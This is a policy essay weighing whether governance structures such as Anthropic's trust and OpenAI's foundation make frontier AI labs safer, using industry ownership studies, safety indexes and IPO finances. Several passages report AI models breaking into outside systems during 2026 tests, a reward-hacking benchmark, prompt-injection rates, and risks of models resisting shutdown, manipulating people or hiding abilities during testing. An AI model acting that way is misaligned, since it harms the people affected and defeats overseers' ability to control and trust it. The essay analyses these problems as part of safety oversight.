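The trustees' right to information is one of the better parts of the design. Under their agreement with the company, they can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' secrets or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees also receive safety briefings and can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. They get advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company, but a manager's decision to launch a model would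 not obviously count.

In the earlier example, a four-week delay would make a release safer but cost the lab $2 billion. If Anthropic's managers wanted to launch next week and the trustees wanted them to wait, the trustees could ask for the test results and argue their case, but they could not order a delay. The board could order one if four of its seven members agreed. If the trust's three directors voted for the delay and the founders' three voted against it, the seventh director would decide.

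If the seventh director prefers to launch, the trustees lose, because they cannot replace that person without the nominating committee. They could dismiss one of their own three for wavering, but the replacement would still have to balance profit against the public interest. If the seventh director votes to wait, the managers must obey. The founders could then ask the employees to help overrule the trust, but a stockholder vote would probably take longer than the four weeks. So the trust could win a short delay, but it would probably lose a long dispute with the founders if the staff supported them.

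Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, reached much the same conclusion in La Nación's article, saying the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority". The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive either, since only the directors can. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in 2023 that the trust lacks this power, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no mention of the trust having it in the prospectus.

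TIME reports that during the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap that she could see it happening. The founders now have a much stronger position than Altman had, so a sudden dismissal of Dario Amodei looks unlikely, but that position also protects him from a board that has carefully considered removing him.

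OpenAI's committee can halt a release directly, and its directors must ignore profit on safety questions. Anthropic's trust has neither advantage. However, its trustees hold no shares and don't sit on the company's board, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's company. Anthropic's trustees are therefore more independent than the Foundation's directors, but have less power over a particular decision.

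### Mythos, the Pentagon and the paused training

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave access only to a few dozen organisations that make or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The trustees were reportedly involved in the decision. If so, they acted as advisers, because the trust has no vote on releases and the directors it had chosen became a majority of the board only about a week after the announcement.

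The limited release is an example of a lab holding back its strongest product because of a danger to outsiders. But a wave of hacking with an Anthropic model would also have hurt the company, and large organisations were willing to buy a tool that could find their weaknesses. We can't tell from this decision what Anthropic would do if caution brought it no commercial advantage.

The dispute with the Pentagon cost Anthropic more. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. The department later demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without a human. When the department's deadline passed on 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense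 Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to any firm that works for the military.

Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. In June, Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* relayed a CNBC report that mentioned continuing tensions over the models.

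Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Any such loss is hard to see in the company's total revenue. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than 13 times the figure a year earlier, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The $200 million contract was equal to about 1 per cent of that half-year revenue.

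Dario Amodei announced the refusal in his own name and needed no approval from the trust. The dispute is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's managers will give up money for a principle, and that the company could survive doing it. It is weak evidence for premise 3, which concerns a body that overrules managers, because the directors of an ordinary corporation could also have refused.

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, the company reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and, after the break-ins, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Anthropic did not need an outside order to pause them, and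 OpenAI's managers also made their own pauses that summer.

These are ordinary engineering management decisions, and the trust is too far from them to act quickly. It would have to influence them through the directors, especially those on the board's safety and risk committee. According to KSL, the committee's members are Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust chose. Narasimhan runs a drug company and knows a good deal about testing dangerous products, but outsiders cannot see what the committee asked of management that summer.

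In all three cases the managers seem to have wanted the cautious course, so the trust had nobody to overrule. The trust would face a harder test if the founders sincerely thought a release was safe and the trustees did not. It might have objected in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but it did not prevent the change.

### What investors bought

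Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Supporters of its structure can treat the sale as proof that investors will buy into a company that is free to forgo profit. Anthropic had told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It had also warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, and investors still paid $81 billion. Because of these warnings, shareholders can't easily claim they expected an ordinary company, which should help directors who later choose safety over profit.

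The sale was smaller than the roughly $100 billion that Mint reported Anthropic was hoping for, though the governance may have had nothing to do with that. The more serious problem is that buyers were mainly paying for growth, and an investor can accept a warning about forgone profit because he thinks the company will never act on it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

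Earlier companies give little guidance. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto had no legal force. The listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva Systems, are far smaller than Anthropic, and none makes a product that could cause a catastrophe.

Critics can see the listing as the start of pressure that will weaken the mission. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, a limit that the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticises, so the pressure would have to come through the share price. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and delays a model at a cost of $2 billion. That cost alone should lower its value by about 0.13 per cent. But if investors took the delay as a sign of many more and cut their valuation of the company by 5 per cent, the owners would lose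 $75 billion. Staff with shares would bear part of that loss, and staff are part of the group that can overrule the trust.

Anthropic may also need investors again. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its business had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it used up billions. Large customers could also put pressure on it. Five of them provided a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article on the prospectus. On revenue of about $33 billion,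 that is an average of more than $1.6 billion each, so losing one to a faster rival would hurt its revenue.

Anthropic listed drift from its mission among its risks and named competition, the departure of senior people and its own rapid growth as possible causes, newmoney reports. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. These promises reduce what the founders would personally gain from a risky release, but a high share price would still appeal to them because it would mean more money for the causes they support.

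The listing should at least make Anthropic easier to watch. Gadinis expects the company to answer investors' many questions, partly because securities law requires it and partly because the company wants their trust. Investors will mostly ask about revenue, but a dangerous incident affects revenue too, so some of the answers should be useful to people who care about safety.

What investors agreed to depends on what Anthropic told them about the danger. Mowshowitz's main complaint was that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats getting AI to pursue the right goals as mostly an ordinary technical problem. He thought Anthropic was trying to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and was playing down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

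Other readers had the opposite impression. The Straits Times noted that risk factors take up nearly a third of the document, more than twice the space Anthropic spends describing what it does. They include a warning that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks" and that models might resist shutdown, hide information or manipulate people. The Los Angeles Times thought it extraordinary that a company would tell buyers this.

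Both accounts can be accurate. Because companies list even remote dangers, an investor who reads 94 pages of risk factors learns little about which ones the company takes most seriously. Anthropic disclosed the risk of extinction but, on Mowshowitz's reading, did much less to explain how likely it thinks extinction is or how much profit it would give up to prevent it. If he is right, investors accepted a general possibility of lost profit but could still be surprised the first time Anthropic gives up a large amount.

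## Whether the form of ownership changes how careful a company is

Managers at OpenAI and Anthropic ordered most of the known pauses themselves, so neither company's history is a strong test of premise 3, that a governing body with a public duty and override power can reduce the risk. Older industries offer more evidence. Economists have studied nuclear plants and nursing homes that changed owners, profitable and unprofitable airlines, and companies owned by foundations.

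### Where accidents cost the owner money

Until the late 1990s, almost all American nuclear reactors belonged to utilities that charged prices set by state or federal regulators. When some states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent power producers, which sell electricity at market prices. Some politicians feared that the new owners would neglect safety to keep the reactors running.

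*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares how safety changed at the reactors the utilities sold with how it changed over the same years at the reactors they kept. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all reactors alike, such as a new federal rule, and of any lasting difference between the two groups. The safety measures included fires, radiation doses to workers and enforcement actions by the federal regulator. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and it improved on some measures. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) finds that the sold reactors also produced about 10 per cent more electricity, mainly because they shut down less often and for less time.

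Both results make sense if the faults that frighten the public are often the same ones that shut down the reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour brings in $960,000 a day. An independent producer loses all of that during an unplanned shutdown, while a regulated utility could often pass much of the cost on to its customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor shut down.

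No reactor in Hausman's sample melted down, so she could only measure the smaller faults that might lead to a meltdown. US law also caps what the industry must pay after an accident at roughly $16 billion, so owners have the weakest financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Most of the utilities were themselves profit-making companies, so Hausman compared a weaker profit motive with a stronger one, and her results do not show how a charity would have run the reactors.

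Nancy Rose (1990) studied profitability rather than ownership in *Profitability and Product Quality*. She followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines later had more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. An airline short of cash may postpone maintenance or train its pilots less, but it is hard to rule out that bad management makes some airlines both unprofitable and unsafe. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that an airline's shares fell after a serious crash, but by much less than the crash cost society.

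If AI labs are like airlines, a lab that is running out of money will take more risks whatever its charter requires. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a filing that Lévesque cites. That loss is about 4 per cent of revenue, which a company with Anthropic's cash can easily bear. OpenAI's losses worry its investors more. Rose's result therefore gives some support to defenders of commercial structures, who say that a lab needs easy access to capital.

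### Where harm is hard to see

Nursing homes show what can happen when nobody notices poor care. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and colleagues, 2024) studied American homes bought by private equity firms, which usually borrow heavily to buy a business and aim to sell it within a few years. These homes took in healthier patients on average, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made them look safer than they were. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues relied on the fact that people tend to choose a home close to where they live, since distance should have little to do with how ill a patient is.

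After this correction, private equity ownership raised deaths among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, by 11 per cent. If 17 of every 100 patients would have died anyway, that is nearly two more deaths per 100. Gupta and colleagues also found that the homes employed fewer nurses and met care standards less well. A home that cuts a nursing shift saves money the same day, and Medicare goes on paying. Families can seldom tell whether better care would have prevented a death, and inspectors visit about once a year.

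Private equity is an extreme case, and most American nursing homes were already run for profit. A better comparison for premise 3 is between commercial homes and charitable ones. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore et al., 2009) reviewed 82 studies. All statistically significant differences favoured the charitable homes in 40 studies and the commercial homes in three. The rest had mixed results. Most of the studies could not fully separate the owner's effect from differences between patients, but the results heavily favour the charitable homes. They are the best evidence that a charity takes more care where customers cannot judge the service. However, those charities run the homes themselves, whereas the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of a company that has its own managers and outside investors.

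### Companies that belong to foundations

Denmark has a closer match to OpenAI's structure. Foundations control several of the country's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Caspar Rose, 2004) found that listed foundation-owned companies did not perform worse financially than other listed companies.

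These findings count against the claim that a company needs profit-seeking owners to prosper, which bears on premise 5. They are weaker evidence about safety, because Thomsen and his colleagues measured debt, survival and manager turnover, not harm to outsiders. Founders also tend to leave a foundation a company that is already successful, which could partly explain why these companies last so long.

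Novo Nordisk's foundation holds about 28 per cent of the company's shares but 77 per cent of its votes. It used that power in October 2025, when the chair and six other directors stepped down because of a dispute with the foundation over how quickly to change the board after the company had lost ground to a rival in weight-loss drugs. A foundation with a minority stake can therefore overrule a large listed company's board, but this one did so to make the company more competitive.

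The German engineering company Bosch separates money from votes much as Anthropic does. A charity owns about 94 per cent of the capital, while a separate trust holds about 93 per cent of the votes and has almost no claim on the profits. Bosch still supplied the engine software that Volkswagen and other carmakers used to cheat emissions tests, and in 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined it €90 million for failing to supervise its staff properly. The extra pollution harmed people who could not detect it, and neither the charity nor the trust prevented it. The case shows that trustees without a financial stake may know too little about the engineering to catch this kind of harm, though one scandal cannot establish that Bosch was worse than its competitors.

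### Which of these cases AI resembles

The studies fit a simple explanation, though there are too few of them to establish it. Profit encourages safety when an accident quickly stops the owner from earning and a regulator is watching. When the harm is hard to see, owners can increase their profit by taking less care.

An AI model sold to businesses is fairly close to the airline case, because customers notice when a model deletes their files. Tests inside a lab are more like care in a nursing home, since no outsider is present and the lab decides what to record. But the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did interrupt production, because OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, much as a reactor closes after an accident. That pause came after a victim had noticed the attack, however, and a lab whose agents escape unnoticed faces no such interruption.

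Regulators also watch AI labs much less closely than they watch reactors. California requires large labs to publish a safety framework and can fine a lab up to $1 million for each violation of it, about what a large reactor loses in one day out of service. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) says the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

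This may change. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three bills before the US Congress in early December 2026 that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One would require a licence before release, which in their view would formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House had also given frontier labs until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Approval before release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test, but an auditor with access to such tests might have.

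The comparison with nuclear power weakens further as AI systems become more capable. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved by learning from accidents, which may be impossible if the first serious accident is irreversible. Unlike a reactor, an advanced AI system might also hide its dangerous abilities during testing. So premise 3 matters most for the dangers that resemble poor care in a nursing home, but a governing body can only help if it has better information than families and annual inspectors have.

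### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders negotiated for more independence for years afterwards. Parmy Olson (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* that they had proposed a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 and, two years later, after ChatGPT's success, merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

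Independence inside a larger company might not have lasted anyway. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board responsible for the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. Unilever then sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company, which continued sales in the territories. On a smaller scale, DeepMind had appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its work with British hospitals, and the panel closed after Google took over the health team.

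*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) recounts how a Google manager told Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and other employees in 2020 to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take their names off it. Gebru lost her job after objecting, and Google dismissed Mitchell about two months later, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security rules. The paper concludes that profit-making companies must by definition put returns first, which goes too far because Delaware courts give directors of ordinary companies wide room to forgo profit. Researchers also left OpenAI over safety while a charity controlled it.

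The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, lists Meta simply as a for-profit company, but Meta's governance is unusual too. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, holds about 61 per cent of the votes with about 13 per cent of the shares, so he can give up profit for anything he believes in. Meta's virtual-reality division, for example, lost more than $70 billion between 2021 and 2025, while some shareholders objected. No investor could stop him from spending as much on safety, but nobody could make him do it either.

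xAI has changed its legal form twice. It started as an ordinary company in Nevada in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation a month later, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it gave up that status without announcing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, it went on describing itself in court as a benefit corporation until May 2025, in its case against OpenAI. When OpenAI's spokesperson defended the plan to end the charity's control by pointing out that xAI was a public benefit corporation, xAI was no longer one. SpaceX, which Elon Musk also controls, bought xAI in February 2026.

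The same person controlled xAI throughout, so its status as a benefit corporation never gave anyone else power over the company. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people with no stake in the company's profits choose at least some of the directors. Their right to choose directors is more likely to matter than benefit corporation status.

### What the scores measure

The Future of Life Institute has graded labs on safety since 2024. For its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the American scale, on which 4 is an A and 0 is an F. The table shows scores for five of the companies from the July 2025 edition, the December 2025 edition (*AI Safety Index*, 2025) and the latest one.

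| Lab | Who chooses most of the board | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trustees, with the founders' consent for one seat | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | A charity | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly two founders | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Its founder | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Its founder | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

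Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in all three of these editions, as supporters of premise 3 would expect, although Google DeepMind had finished ahead of OpenAI in the first edition, in December 2024. But company structure is one of the indicators, so a lab with a charity or a trust gains points for having one. The institute's overall score is the average of six areas. Without governance and accountability, the area that contains this indicator, the order stays the same, but Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from 0.65 to about 0.5. Ordinary companies also differ greatly. Google DeepMind scored 1.54 points more than the Chinese company DeepSeek, so whatever separates those two affects the score more than whatever separates Anthropic from Google DeepMind.

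Even the leaders scored poorly on existential safety, the part of the index closest to this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and every other company an F. The reviewers could judge only what companies had published or reported in the institute's survey, and evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI changed its form of ownership in October 2025, which allows a rough version of Hausman's comparison. OpenAI's score rose by 0.18 between July 2025 and July 2026. Google DeepMind's and Meta's scores each rose by about 0.25, though their ownership did not change, and Anthropic's barely moved. OpenAI's change seems to have made no visible difference, perhaps because the charity kept control of the board or because the scale is too coarse to detect a difference.

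Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI looked more narrowly at the safety frameworks of 12 companies, scoring each on 65 criteria adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice already in use on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so every company could improve its framework. The researchers scored only written commitments and did not check whether the companies kept them.

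The governance results are the most relevant. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer or similar role in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned one, but OpenAI did not, despite having a charity above it. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. In most labs, then, a board that wanted independent information about a release would have no officer or auditor whose job was to provide it. Cohere's total score was low even though it mentioned such a role, so naming a risk officer does not make the rest of a framework strong.

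Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its first results, from December 2026. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of cases and two Anthropic models in 4.1 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. Attackers succeeded against its strongest model 2.3 per cent of the time.

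Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of Google's lighter models, so the comparison on reward hacking is partly unfair. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, but the connection is relevant when an OpenAI model ranks first. Customers pay to avoid both faults, so neither result is much evidence about a danger that would harm only people who are not customers.

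### What the labs did in 2026

Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?*, which the AI Now Institute published on 19 November 2026, is the most direct study of the question. The institute researches the social effects of AI and is generally critical of the industry. Lévesque compared the legal structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. Their structures differ, and OpenAI's has changed over time, so if structure mattered, their conduct should differ too. She found that all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interest, because frontier AI needs so much capital that every lab depends on the people who supply it.

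Lévesque wrote in *Coming Soon* (2026), the announcement of the report, that stock-market listings would weaken the labs' incentive to put their mission first. But she also thought listings would give critics new tools, because shareholders can campaign and listed companies are legally accountable for what they tell investors under securities law.

The four largest labs' retreat from their promises to pause fits her conclusion well. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop on their own if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI did so despite having governing bodies meant to resist this kind of pressure. All four had also relaxed bans on military work.

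Her conclusion is too strong if she means it to cover every conflict. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which led to a lost contract and a long dispute, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions may have served the companies' long-term interests, but if any decision that might eventually be profitable counts as financial, no conduct could disprove her claim. It is fairer to say that the labs sometimes give up revenue but have not given up their place at the frontier.

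Labs with different forms of ownership have also had similar safety incidents. During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached outside systems. OpenAI had a charity above it, Anthropic had a trust, Google's lab was part of an ordinary corporation and Meta's answered to its founder. In September Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, so a company with no special governance also held something back, as OpenAI and Anthropic had.

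These incidents are much harder to compare than Hausman's. Federal rules require every nuclear operator to report the same kinds of event, while labs mostly choose what to disclose. A lab that runs more tests of hacking ability will have more escapes, and one that checks its records carefully will find more of them. xAI may have made no similar admission only because it looked less. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

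### How much five companies can prove

If ownership made no difference and chance alone decided the order of the five labs in the table, Anthropic and OpenAI would still take the top two places one time in ten. Their lead is therefore weak evidence that ownership matters, even before considering why the labs differ. People who fear AI founded both companies, and such people are likely to hire safety researchers and to set up unusual governing bodies. The two companies might have scored just as high without a trust or a charity.

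Companies also choose their own structures and change them for financial reasons. xAI dropped its benefit status, and OpenAI removed its profit caps to please investors. A critic quoted by Fortune in June 2026 would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen any conditions that got in the way of a stock-market listing. If labs tend to remove the constraints that burden them, the constraints that remain will be the ones that have burdened them little so far. Comparing today's labs would then understate what a firm constraint could achieve.

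Five companies can refute some general claims. A mission-based structure does not guarantee that a lab keeps its safety promises, because Anthropic and OpenAI both weakened theirs. An ordinary corporation is not necessarily reckless, because Google DeepMind scores close to OpenAI. But we cannot estimate the average effect of a trust or a charity from five companies, and we can learn especially little from them about rare decisions. If a governing body would stop one release in 30, a lab that releases six models a year has a 54 per cent chance of going three years without a veto. In that case, we could not tell it apart from a lab whose governing body would never stop a release.

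## What happens when one lab holds back and its rivals do not

A governing body that stops a lab may not make the world safer. Investors may refuse to finance a company whose plans a safety committee can overturn, and without their money it cannot train frontier models. If the investors stay, a less careful rival may use the pause to overtake the lab. Both objections count against premise 5, that the drawbacks of safety-oriented governance do not outweigh the gain. Many people who raise them also reject premise 4, because they think laws that bind every lab would avoid both problems.

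### OpenAI's case for ordinary shares

OpenAI has argued twice that it could not raise enough money under its existing structure. In 2019 it stopped relying on donations and created the capped-profit company. According to Chan Loui, in the agreements OpenAI asked investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and the company had no obligation to make a profit. By one estimate investors still put in more than $20 billion. In December 2024 OpenAI wanted far more, and said investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The next funding round, in April 2025, partly supported that claim. Investors agreed to provide $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, but OpenAI might have had to return $20 billion if it did not restructure by the end of the year.

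The legal reply is that the charity exists to make AGI benefit humanity, not to build it first, and could pursue that purpose more slowly and with less money. OpenAI also argued that it was changing only its activities, since the charity would still benefit humanity by spending its share of the profits. Chan Loui found this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main activity was overseeing a particular company.

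This reply is stronger in law than in practice. A charity that runs the fifth-best lab may be faithful to its purpose and still have little influence over how AGI turns out, unless it can do more good by funding research or helping a better-placed lab. So the objection would be serious if investors regularly refused to finance labs with mission-based control, and Anthropic's fundraising is the best available test of whether they do.

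### What investors paid for Anthropic

Anthropic has raised large sums under its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an online essay about the company's safety policy. In May it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

Anthropic (2026) announced the final terms of its stock-market listing on 20 November. It sold shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. The banks managing the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more shares, which raised the proceeds of the public offering from the $81 billion first reported to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. The two sales raised $119.5 billion before fees, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic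 IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). On the first day of trading, the shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price and closed 17 per cent above it, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

In early October, buyers expected to pay more because they thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut that to about $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Neither event had much to do with governance. Before the filing, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) had rated governance the most uncertain item on its scorecard, because nobody knew how much control the founders would have or whether the trust would keep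 its status. Investors knew both by the time Anthropic set its price range, and the shares still sold above that range.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is a crude test for a governance discount. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized July-to-September revenue. OpenAI's investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, or 31 times its revenue on the same basis. Dislike of mission-based control cannot easily explain Anthropic's lower multiple, because OpenAI's directors must ignore profit on safety questions. Private investors also tend to receive protections that buyers of listed shares do not, which raises the valuation they agree to.

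Even a real discount would have cost the lab little. If the price had been 10 per cent lower, Anthropic could have raised the same sum by selling about 157 million more shares, less than 1 per cent of the company. The existing owners would have been poorer, but the lab could still have bought its computers.

### Why investors may not mind

Anthropic's success may be partly explained by investors' doubt that its trust will ever cost them much. If they see a 2 per cent chance that the trust will one day halve the company's value, they should take 1 per cent off the price, which nobody would notice. At a 40 per cent chance, they should take off 20 per cent. Their estimate is probably closer to the lower figure, because the founders and employees can overrule the trust, and the trust cannot itself stop a release.

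OpenAI's investors behaved as if they reasoned this way. They pressed for an end to the profit caps, which would have cost them money if the company did extremely well. They have kept investing while the charity appoints the directors, because that power costs them nothing until the charity uses it against them. In November 2026 OpenAI secured another $11 billion, according to Nairametrics.

Anthropic's investors did accept one safety delay they knew about. The company had disclosed in its prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for a new model by more than a month. It did so to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It also warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". When Dario Amodei publicised the delay on 30 November, the shares rose about 7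 per cent. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the news. The delay was also too short to test investors' patience much.

Anthropic would find a much longer halt hard to afford, whatever its shareholders thought. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, it has committed since late 2025 to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, however its business does. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If it released nothing for a year, its sales would probably fall while its bills continued. Several buyers of its non-voting shares make those chips, so they may have invested hoping for future orders, with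 little thought for the trust.

The money makes a shorter pause easier to survive. Anthropic had about $131 billion before the listing and raised about $118 billion from it, before fees. A lab with that much cash can refuse to launch a model without having to ask its investors for more the next month. The evidence supports a limited version of the capital objection. Mission-based control has not stopped a lab from raising money, but no governing body has yet imposed a large loss on its investors and then asked them for more money.

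### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Competition has already changed what Anthropic is willing to promise. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. It removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company replaced it with regular Risk Reports, which outside experts review in certain cases, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but non-binding. It also turned some of its safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

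Anthropic raised its $30 billion in the same month, which invites suspicion, but Kaplan's reason may still be right. Let *w* be the chance that a lab leads the race if it does not pause, *a* the chance that its model then causes a catastrophe, and *b* the chance of a catastrophe if a rival leads instead. A pause lowers the lab's own risk by *d*, but also lowers its chance of leading by *k*. It reduces the total risk if

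(*w* − *k*) × *d* > *k* × (*b* − *a*).

The left side is the benefit when the lab leads despite the pause, and the right side is the added danger when the pause gives the rival the lead.

In an invented example, a lab has a 50 per cent chance of leading and a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe if it does. A pause cuts that risk to 3 per cent but also lowers the lab's chance of leading from 50 to 40 per cent.

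| Risk if the rival leads | Total risk without a pause | Total risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| 6% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 8% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 7.2% |

In this example the pause backfires only if the rival is more than twice as dangerous as the lab that pauses. People who run labs are likely to overestimate that ratio, because they tend to trust their own lab more than the others. If each of two equally careful labs estimates its own risk at 4 per cent and the other's at 10 per cent, both will refuse to pause, although a pause by either would help.

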